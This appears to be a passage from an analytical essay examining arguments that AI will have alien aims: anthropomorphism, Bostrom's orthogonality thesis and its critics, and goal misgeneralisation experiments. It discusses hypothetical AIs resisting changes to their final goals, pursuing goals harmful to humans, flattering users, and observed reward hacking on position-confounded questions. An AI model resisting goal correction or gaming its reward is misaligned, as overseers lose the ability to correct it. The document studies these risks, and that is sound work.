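Yudkowsky illustrates mistakes about motives with the covers of old science fiction magazines, some of which showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. An alien with a wholly different evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive.

Yudkowsky doubts that the artist reasoned about alien desires. The artist found the woman attractive, took attractiveness to be a property of the woman herself, and assumed that any creature would respond to it. The probability theorist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of mistake the mind projection fallacy. People commit it when they treat a fact about their own minds as a fact about the thing they are thinking about. For example, calling a phenomenon mysterious can make the mystery sound like part of the phenomenon, when it is only the speaker's ignorance.

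The later account by Yudkowsky and Soares differs slightly, in that the artist does imagine the alien's point of view but brings his own desires along. This version of the mistake may be easier to avoid, because a person who knows they are imagining an alien's point of view can check what they have brought to it, while a person who thinks they are only looking at the woman has no reason to check.

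Both accounts are guesses about what an artist was thinking. The artist may have known that insects don't desire women and painted the cover for the humans who bought the magazine. The example therefore illustrates the fallacy but is weak evidence that people commit it.

People can also repeat the mistake after it has been pointed out. Yudkowsky imagines the illustrator replying that the alien may start out liking hard exoskeletons, but after meeting human women it will realise that soft skin is nicer and use its advanced technology to change its own tastes. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy at one remove. The illustrator no longer assumes that the alien starts with human tastes, but still assumes that it would reason its way to them. Soft skin is nicer only by human tastes, so an alien that likes exoskeletons would see a plan to start liking soft skin as a plan to acquire bad taste.

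The same thing can happen in an argument about AI. Someone who stops assuming that a machine will start out with human values may say instead that it will notice its goal is pointless and choose a better one. Step 3 covers whether great intelligence could lead a mind to better goals, but the word "pointless" needs the same scrutiny as "nicer".

Yudkowsky adds that a long chain of reasoning gives the error many places to enter, and that if imagining ourselves in the alien's place first suggested a conclusion, no later argument changes where the belief came from. That is true, but the later argument can still provide good evidence for the belief. To show that an argument smuggles in a human assumption, a critic must find the step where the assumption enters, as Yudkowsky can with the illustrator.

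### Treating AI as a "mere machine"

People who stop imagining themselves in an AI's place may instead assume that it is only a machine and will behave mechanically, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider an equally bad guide. They call this mechanomorphism, a word the psychologist Linnda Caporael had already used in the title of a 1986 paper. Their main example is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion.

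In 1989 an interviewer told Kasparov that computers had beaten two top grandmasters, Lajos Portisch and Bent Larsen, and asked whether a computer would ever be world champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" he said. He thought a machine would always be a tool to help players prepare. He said that intelligence included intuition and imagination, and asked the interviewer to picture a machine writing poetry or a novel, or conducting the interview.

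In February 1996 Garry Kasparov played a chess match against an early version of Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM. In the first game it pushed a pawn to where he could easily take it. Kasparov thought this "a wonderful and extremely human move", because it damaged his pawn structure but brought the computer no immediate gain. He had believed that a computer couldn't foresee the long-term consequences of such damage. He lost the game but won the match, and concluded that the machine had a "weird", inefficient and inflexible sort of intelligence that left him a few more years at the top, but he lost a match to Deep Blue in 1997.

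Kasparov was right that Deep Blue had no feel for a position. It scored positions with a fairly simple formula and used most of its computation to look ahead through possible moves. But weak pawns tend to cause problems later in the game, and a program that looks far enough ahead will find those problems without any concept of pawn structure. Deep Blue also had no passion for chess. A young player who lost all desire to win would soon stop improving, but Deep Blue had never depended on desire. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Kasparov's expectation to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

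They conclude that he was still anthropomorphizing, because he pictured a human player, took away the parts that seemed least mechanical, and expected the remainder to play badly. Both errors come from assuming that a mind has to work like ours if it works at all. Some stories combine the two. In *The Matrix*, for example, cold, logical machines feel disgust at human emotion.

Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that people make the "mere machine" mistake because human brains sort the world sharply into animals and objects. They cite patients with brain damage who can no longer recognise animals but can still recognise objects, and others with the opposite problem. This is reasonable evidence that the brain handles the two separately, but it doesn't show that the separation leads people to underrate computers.

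Kasparov's reasoning was also better than the example suggests. According to a footnote to the same page, today's best chess programs combine search with neural networks that evaluate positions without searching ahead, and they play worse without those networks. So he was right that something like intuition helps. And in 1996 he predicted Deep Blue well enough to beat it. He noticed from watching its play that it played aimlessly when it had no concrete target, so he avoided giving it one. This is close to the approach Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, which is to reason from how an AI is made and how it behaves.

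### When imagining ourselves works

Predicting animals' behavior by assuming they think like us has a mixed record. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the method's failures in the late nineteenth century, when George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, wrote of scorpions attempting suicide and foxes seeking revenge after failed hunts. Crowds later admired Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was reading the questioner's face and posture.

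Psychologists reacted by refusing to mention animals' thoughts and feelings, which was also a mistake. After Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees fishing for termites with sticks in 1960, researchers gradually found that beliefs and intentions explained apes' behavior well. Apes are close relatives of ours, so our own minds are a fair first guess at theirs.

With more distant animals, researchers have done best when they corrected for the differences. Gibbons once seemed unable to use tools because they ignored the ones researchers laid on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are suited to swinging rather than picking things up from a flat surface. When the researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. The researchers still had to imagine themselves in the gibbon's situation, but with a gibbon's hands.

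Mike Dacey's *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias* treats intuitive anthropomorphism as a mental shortcut that probably leads to errors in many cases but not in all, and we can't know which until we test it. On this view, we can't tell whether a prediction is true just from knowing that we made it by imagining ourselves in another creature's place.

Language models are the hardest case to classify because they share no ancestors with us but learn from text that people wrote. Imagining what a person would say is therefore often a good way to guess what a model will say, and it sometimes helps in working out how to use one. Asterisk reports that an early model, GPT-3, often failed mathematical word problems but could solve them when the user added "Let's think step by step". Many people would also do better if they could write out their working.

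Good predictions under ordinary conditions don't show that two minds are alike underneath. Anyone who expected the horse Clever Hans to answer arithmetic questions correctly would have been right as long as the questioner knew the answer, because Hans was responding to the questioner's unconscious cues. Asterisk warns that the risk of being misled this way may be greater with language models, because developers train them to please people and they readily pick up what a user expects. Someone who treats a model as conscious may get replies that make it seem conscious.

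A reader's comment on the essay *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* goes much further in defending anthropomorphism. The commenter argues that comparing a general AI to humans is justified because it is by definition a system that thinks, as humans and almost nothing else do. The commenter adds that the comparison had some predictive success, because it favoured brain-inspired methods, which did turn out to work. This is a good reason to expect similarities in how an AI learns. But an AI could learn as people do and still want things that no person wants, so we can infer much less about its aims from the comparison.

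Step 2 should therefore be weakened from "the analogy fails" to the claim that imagining ourselves in an AI's place tells us little about its aims unless we have separate grounds for thinking it resembles us in the relevant way. Common ancestry provides those grounds for chimpanzees, but for AI they would have to come from training or from a long record of behaviour in varied conditions, which is why so much of the dispute depends on step 4.

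### Vengeful and power-hungry machines

If we shouldn't assume that an AI will be kind because we would be, we also shouldn't assume that it will be resentful or ambitious. The optimists on the Lex Fridman Podcast applied the warning this way when they saw no motive for AI to threaten anyone. Venkatesh Rao makes a related complaint in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He thinks that sentences about AI can be readable even when their terms are too badly posed to mean anything. He prefers a model of AI based on time instead of human traits, and it doesn't give him any unusual fears.

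Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the critics about revenge. They reject the claim that AIs will turn on humanity because people worked them hard without pay, even though it favours their side, because an intelligent machine need not have the circuitry behind human resentment. They also reject the opposite story, in which an AI blindly carries out its instructions and never realises that people wanted something else. A sufficiently capable AI would know what its operators meant. They fear that it wouldn't care, and would kill people as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

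Power-seeking needs a different answer, because the people who warn about AI do predict it. They base the prediction on instrumental convergence, not on any human appetite for power. Bostrom therefore avoids the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's term "AI drives", which suggests a psychological tug. He points out that people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it.

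Reasoning from an agent's goals can predict behavior that people wouldn't expect from their own case, which suggests that it isn't just a projection of human psychology. Most people value their own survival for its own sake and don't mind much if their values drift over the years. Bostrom expects a software agent that can copy itself to have the opposite priorities. It might have little reason to protect any particular copy, but a strong reason to stop anyone from changing its final goals, because a changed successor would no longer pursue them.

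The prediction still assumes that the AI will make plans about the wider world, and some systems that behave as though they want something don't make such plans. Deep Blue behaved as though it wanted to win, but it could only consider chess moves, so it never tried to acquire a faster processor or to stop IBM from switching it off.

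## Why intelligence does not settle what a mind wants

Step 3 is the claim that intelligence would not lead an AI to outgrow any strange aims it started with. Its main support is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, each point is a possible agent, and an agent can become more intelligent without its final goal changing.

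The words "more or less" cover a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, and that may take some intelligence. And a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.

The plausibility of the orthogonality thesis depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", the ability to work out what will happen and how to bring about a given result. People with different goals can have the same skill, as when a locksmith and a burglar are equally good with locks. If intelligence is this sort of skill, the thesis is hard to deny. Most critics argue instead that a dangerous AI would need another sort of intelligence, or that the thesis has little bearing on the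 AIs people will build.

Bostrom compares AI with an evolved extraterrestrial to show how far an AI's goals could be from ours. Besides caring about food, injury and its young, an alien from a social species might be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of this for its own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against Bostrom that it is unrealistic to separate intelligence completely from values, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect intelligence and values to come together in animals, and Bostrom uses much the same reasoning to predict the alien's motives. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of AI. A learning system does need something to direct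 its learning, but AI developers choose the training signal that does this, and it need not have anything to do with survival.

### Hume, and what happens if he was wrong

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. The belief that a glass contains water, for example, doesn't make people drink unless they are thirsty. Even if every sufficiently intelligent mind came to believe that killing people is wrong, Hume would have denied that this belief could give it the humanlike aim of not killing anyone unless it also wanted to avoid doing wrong.

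Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true without it.

- Beliefs might motivate an agent, but less strongly than its existing desires do. A smoker can feel some pull from the belief that he ought to quit and light another cigarette anyway.
- Some beliefs might be strong enough to change what an agent wants, but an agent could become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring them.
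- A highly intelligent system might have a constitution "so alien" that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires. A theory about how beliefs produce desires would then have nothing to apply to.

The possibility of strong existing desires is the best supported of these, because we can observe it in people. The possibility of an alien constitution is the least supported, because nobody has shown that a system without anything like beliefs could be superintelligent. Bostrom also adds the condition that someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal, which comes close to assuming the thesis for minds of this kind.

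The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay from February 2026, rejects the picture of an agent with final goals. It argues that rational people fit their actions to practices rather than directing them at final goals. A practice is a network of actions together with the standards for judging them, and mathematics and friendship would be natural examples. If this is right, Bostrom's graph describes people poorly. However, the essay also argues that rational AIs shouldn't have goals, and this advice would be unnecessary if nobody could build an AI that had them.

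### A man who doesn't mind about Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will happen on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone else. But on Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over the slightest ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this Future-Tuesday-Indifference and thought it irrational.

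Bostrom doesn't dispute Parfit's verdict, but he points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. He might find the best surgeon in the country, negotiate a discount, and book a painful operation without anaesthetic for a Tuesday. That skill would make him highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with the view that some goals are foolish, irrational or evil, as long as an agent could pursue them skilfully.

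*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* (2023), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, draws the opposite conclusion from the same example and gives the thesis roughly even odds of being true. If it is a fact that pain is equally bad on every day of the week, a mind that understood enough might recognize this, and might also recognize what is wrong with other goals. Bostrom can reply that skill at planning doesn't include recognizing such facts. This reply saves the thesis but raises the question of whether an AI with only that skill could be dangerous.

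### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for existential risk from AI to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true when suitably interpreted, but that together they don't support the conclusion, because "intelligence" means something different in each.

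To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, meaning the full range of human mental abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion that AI is an existential risk doesn't follow. If it means general intelligence in both, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a more intelligent AI should be able to do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, it is unclear why the AI would escape control. Deep Blue, for instance, was very good at winning chess games but could only evaluate chess positions.

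Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. A chess program resembles the soldier. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and realise that more computing power, or the death of its opponent, would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this would not also consider whether winning is worth it.

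Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary program that is vastly better at the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first two thoughts but not the others.

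Their own example partly undercuts their argument, though. The general who gives up a battle to win the war is very flexible about means but doesn't question the war. He is formidable because he can move between narrower and wider views of a problem, and he can do this without ever revising his final goal.

### Häggström's answer

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021). He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could think every thought on the list, but argues that it would not accept them all. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same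 number of wins, so on his account the program's intelligence leads it to reject the moral claim.

Häggström also applies Bostrom's point about protecting final goals to an AI that reflects on its own goals. If an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will judge both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keep the one it has. In a summary of his paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), which defends the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives a more familiar example. A footballer who wants his team to win has a reason not to start wanting the other side to win, since he might then change teams.

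Häggström accepts that an AI could change its final goals, but he expects it to do so rarely and because the change serves its old goals. He imagines a far more powerful AI that threatens to smash a paperclip-making AI and destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The paperclip maker works out that giving up its goal will lead to more paperclips, so it gives it up.

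Humans seem not to fit this explanation, since they do revise their goals. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we want, which leads us to try out one aim after another and makes us easily influenced. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody loses through reasoning. Hunger strikers are an awkward case for this view, although they still feel the hunger they override. Dung also thinks the thesis could be true of AI but false of humans, which is a more cautious and probably better position.

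Bales and colleagues have a simpler reply to Müller and Cannon, one that doesn't depend on a theory of what goals are. They point out that some people have threatened large parts of humanity without ever undergoing the self-examination that general intelligence is supposed to bring. The ability to reflect on one's aims therefore doesn't guarantee decent ones, even in a species whose members often care about each other.

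### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute Häggström and Dung's shared assumption that a rational agent will tend to protect its final goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. The paperclip maker can meet this requirement while it still wants paperclips, and once it stops wanting them, it no longer has a goal that it is failing to serve. They conclude that it never violates the requirement by abandoning its goal.

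An obvious reply is that switching goals is itself an action, which the AI chooses while it still wants paperclips. Suppose it expects a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and ten if it switches. If it always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips, it will keep its goal. This prediction holds whether the AI is obeying a requirement of rationality or just behaving as designed.

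But real systems may not choose this way. An AI might not treat a change in its own goals as an option to evaluate, or its goals might shift without any decision, as people's often do. Southan and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that rationality alone requires every intelligent agent to keep its goals. They give no reason to expect an AI that abandons bad goals to adopt good ones.

### If there are moral truths

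Another weak point in Häggström's argument is its assumption that a mind can have a final goal that no insight would change. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems are more valuable. Häggström answered that if an AI switched for this reason, its final goal had never been paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it relies on that assumption. His claim about what "better" means to the Go player similarly assumes that the AI has no standard to go by except its own goal.

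Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow those truths whether or not its designers wanted it to.

Häggström argues that moral realism alone wouldn't guarantee that an intelligent AI is moral. An AI could work out that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments and still not care. Intelligence would make an AI moral only if there are moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument.

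Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily comes with some motivation or reason to act on it. If the two opinions were independent, roughly 27% of specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI may be neither.

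Dung thinks that even strong internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality well enough to teach it but don't care about it at all. Psychopaths may be real examples. An internalist can accept that such people could exist, but holds that they aren't making genuine moral judgments when they say something is wrong, because a genuine judgment would motivate them. She can say the same of an AI that announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, so internalism doesn't rule out such an AI.

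This seems right, and it shows how much Häggström's Tall Order requires. Genuine moral knowledge would have to motivate, and intelligence would have to guarantee that an agent has such knowledge. But an agent might carry out its plans just as well if it could use moral language skillfully without being moved by it.

An AI that did follow the moral truth might still kill everyone. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book on the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence that acted on this would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are not that arrangement, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humanity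 keeps the Milky Way and nearly everything else becomes hedonium, but a strictly utilitarian AI would have no obvious reason to agree. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse this view.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability. Someone who thought it 30% likely, and who would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, would lower that estimate to 7% if the truth of the Tall Order removed the danger completely. It might not, so moral realism is a reason to be only somewhat less worried.

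### From what is possible to what is likely

Bostrom's thesis is about which minds could exist, so it could be true even if every AI anyone builds turns out to be kind. In a footnote, he concedes that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, would be easy in practice, even if we knew how to build the intelligence.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of a "switcheroo" in which they defend the modest claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, then rely on the much stronger claim that a hostile AI is likely. Salib and Goldstein (2025) similarly complain in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that the classic arguments are counting arguments, which treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals.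 Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with observing that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will constrain the goals of real systems, so the orthogonality thesis might be true but irrelevant.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states that being very intelligent and good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that a system will have any particular final goals, such as human welfare. This modest claim is all that this step of the alien-mind argument needs. It means that an AI's intelligence alone can't justify confidence about its aims, though the way its developers trained it still might.

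Some critics mistakenly use evidence about likelihood to attack a claim about possibility. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests AI models on dilemmas from science fiction and reports that its data appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems seem to acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence. If the results are sound, they give us reason to think the paperclip scenario is unlikely with models of that kind, but they can't show that no possible superintelligence would want paperclips.

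The more relevant question is whether intelligence tends to bring good aims in practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. But this is only weak evidence that intelligence gives people moral insight, because many who left were Jews whom the regime had driven from their posts.

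The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, has a better case. He thinks that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, and he cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, developers couldn't easily remove an AI's moral abilities without damaging its general problem-solving. Language models fit this suggestion to some extent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that they consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, and are therefore much less prone than the AIs of the older stories to exploit a badly worded instruction.

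Dung answers that what a mind can do doesn't determine what it wants. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to follow their advice. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that moral understanding guarantees moral motivation, but it is less convincing against Railton, who claims that the two usually develop together. In most people, understanding that an act is cruel does go with disliking it, and we would need evidence about how AIs learn to know whether the same is true of them.

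Intelligence may also favour certain goals, but not humane ones. Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's final goal as moving around a space of possible goals until it settles. It can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds in full, but only on the true morality if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. Or it may be able to settle on a moderate number of goals, some good for people and some terrible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, predicts one such goal. It grants that a superintelligence with a bizarre goal is logically possible, but argues that among AIs that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open would outlast those that value paperclips. The orthogonality thesis would then be a poor guide to which AIs survive, but people would have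 no reason to feel safer.

### Whether simple goals are easier to build

Bostrom says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi, than one with humanlike values and dispositions. If so, careless or hurried builders would tend to end up with strange minds.

If somebody programs an AI by hand, with a separate place in the design for its goal, it is plausible that a simple goal would be easier to program than human values. A short program can define the digits of pi exactly, while nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about. But some goals that sound simple are harder to specify than others. To make an AI that counts the grains of sand on a beach, the programmer would also have to define what a grain is, whether crushed shell counts, and where the beach ends.

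Developers of trained systems choose a training signal rather than a goal, and a simple signal is easy to write. Dung argues that this supports something like the orthogonality thesis for reinforcement learning, because developers can train a system to excel at raising almost any score, even a meaningless one in a video game. He uses "goal" in a thin sense, in which a system has a goal if it behaves in certain patterns. He leaves open whether many different signals could produce a system that can handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks.

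That open question matters a great deal for Bostrom's claim. A system trained only to count sand would have little reason to learn chemistry, law or how to deceive a bank, and it would be no threat. To be dangerous, it would need broad abilities. Language models get much of this breadth from imitating human text, and Salib and Goldstein argue that such imitation tends to bring roughly humanlike goals along with humanlike reasoning. For such a model, the order of difficulty may be the reverse of what Bostrom supposed, because vaguely humanlike dispositions come with the abilities, and replacing them all with the goal of counting sand would take extra work.

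"Vaguely humanlike" goals still fall far short of a full set of human values that holds up under pressure. Salib and Goldstein also warn that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers resembles the methods behind superhuman board-game programs, and may move models away from humanlike goals. Developers use these reward signals partly because they are simple to specify, as Bostrom's goals were. A simple signal could produce a simple goal, a humanlike one or something else, depending on what training does inside the system.

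## How training could produce strange aims

Step 4 of the argument is that current ways of making AI do not reliably produce humanlike aims. The best-known defence of this step is chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For". They defend the stronger variant of the argument, in which a superintelligence made by anything like current methods will want things that seem pointless to us, whatever its makers intended.

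### Why good behaviour leaves the motive open

Developers directly design very little of a finished AI. A new network's internal numbers are random, and training adjusts them until the output is good. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers 2025) compares the process to growing a plant, which takes water, soil and sunlight but no understanding of photosynthesis.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain what such a process tends to produce. A squirrel hoards nuts because it wants to hoard nuts. It may not know that the nuts will feed it later, and it isn't planning to pass on its genes. To plan that, it would need a brain that could connect winter, hunger and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before such a brain could evolve. Natural selection could produce an instinct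 to hoard much more easily.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to work in a similar way. It strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the system's behaviour now, even if that mechanism is a drive nobody intended. They suspect this is partly why chatbots flatter people. A chatbot that praised users to help them would stop when a user was losing touch with reality, but one with a plain impulse to flatter would carry on.

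They think the problem would remain even if training could somehow produce only AIs with coherent long-term goals and no shallow instincts. As long as people praise exactly what helps them, an AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants people to call it helpful will behave identically, so training can't favor one over the other.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this point formally. Suppose an engineer trains a system to label computer code, and every label in the training data is correct. The system might learn to give the correct label, or it might learn to give the label the engineer would give. Both policies get a perfect score in training, and they differ only on code that would fool the engineer. The paper proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce the wrong one, but the proof doesn't show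 how often this happens.

In the last step of the argument, the system gains new options. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to delight users so that they keep paying. *IABIED Book Review*, an online essay on the book's arguments, explains that delighting people satisfies Mink's inner drives moderately well during training. Once Mink is powerful, it can look for something that satisfies those drives better. Its favourite conversation might be a string of gibberish that no user ever typed, and it might replace humanity with puppets that produce it. Training never ruled this out because the gibberish never came up.

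The flattering chatbot and Mink illustrate different failures. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that training often rewarded chatbots for flattering users. Such a chatbot learned what it was rewarded for, so the mistake was in the reward. Mink's makers rewarded it for delighting people, but it came to want something else. Only Mink's case, which is imaginary, fits the chapter's title.

### Sweeteners, contraception and ice cream

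The human species is Yudkowsky and Soares's main real-world example of Mink's kind of failure. Soares gave this example on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the host asked why the helpfulness of today's chatbots shouldn't reassure us.

In the book, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, so one alien expects people to care only about spreading their genes, and therefore to eat only for nourishment and have sex only to produce children. The other expects people to have a variety of drives that merely used to go along with leaving descendants, such as enjoying tasty food and caring for loved ones, and to keep these drives after they understand evolution. The second alien is right, since people who know what sex is for still use contraception.

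The parts of the comparison line up as follows.

| Part | Eating | Sex | A trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Natural selection | Natural selection | The training procedure |
| Target | Passing on genes | Passing on genes | High reward |
| Proxy | Liking sweet tastes | Enjoying sex | Unknown |
| New environment | Modern food chemistry | Modern contraception | Powers the AI lacked in training |
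| Result | Sucralose, which is sweet but supplies no energy | Sex without children | Unknown |

A proxy is something that correlates with the target in one environment but may not in another. Sweetness was an indirect proxy because it correlated with nutrition, which in turn correlated with leaving descendants. Ice cream is sweet and still feeds people, but it can feed them too much because it has more sugar and fat than our ancestors usually found in one place. Sucralose tastes sweet but provides no energy.

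Nobody desires genetic fitness as such. *The Standard Analogy*, an online dialogue about comparing evolution to AI training, adds that even parental love has become less closely tied to fitness in industrial societies, where people have more ways to care for their loved ones without leaving more descendants. Some products of evolution are even harder to predict. A peacock's tail makes the bird easier for predators to see and slows its escape, and the summary in AI Frontiers attributes such traits partly to chance.

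Unlike natural selection, AI developers have intentions, so training can go wrong in two ways. Developers may reward something other than what they want, or the system may learn a goal other than the one they reward. Only the second has a parallel in evolution, where animals can acquire drives that differ from what selection favors. The analogy therefore doesn't cover badly chosen rewards, which could make AI worse than the evolutionary case. An experiment to test the analogy should give a system the right reward and see whether it still learns the wrong goal.

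### Wrong goals from the right reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the coin experiment that a critic of counting arguments cited. In the game, CoinRun, a computer-controlled player had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earned it 10 points and was the only way to score. The layout varied from level to level, but in training the coin was always by the wall at the right end.

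When the researchers put the coin in random places, the player still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. It might have been heading for the wall, but further tests suggested it was simply going right.

Langosco and colleagues call cases like this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its abilities in situations unlike those it met in training, but pursues a goal other than the one its makers rewarded. The researchers make "pursues a goal" precise by comparing the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent trying to earn some reward (p_agt) with its probability if the system is a mechanism without a goal (p_dev). Goal misgeneralisation requires a low score on the intended reward and, on average, p_agt > p_dev. A player that froze when the coin moved would also get a low score, but it would have lost its ability rather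 than shown a different goal.

The same thing happened in other games. One program learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and was then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Another program earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the program routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless. Collecting keys, an instrumental goal, had come to guide its behaviour as if it were a final goal.

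More varied training often helps, though it is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough. The critic was right that a few randomly placed coins in training greatly help the CoinRun player, and more of them help further. In a later replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the player to find them anywhere. But in a maze where cheese appeared somewhere near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' program still relied on location unless training spread the cheese over quite a large area.

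Ordinary testing may not reveal a problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to prevent the problem by concentrating training on levels where a program falls furthest short of the best possible score. Programs trained with each of its methods scored highly on mazes with the cheese in the corner, whether or not they had learned to look for cheese. The difference appeared only when the cheese was somewhere else. Language models can learn the wrong thing in a similar way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and it learned to favour that position.

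These programs hardly seem alien. A child who had always found the coin at the right-hand end might run there too. The experiments show that a system trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, but people can easily recognise the wrong goals afterwards.

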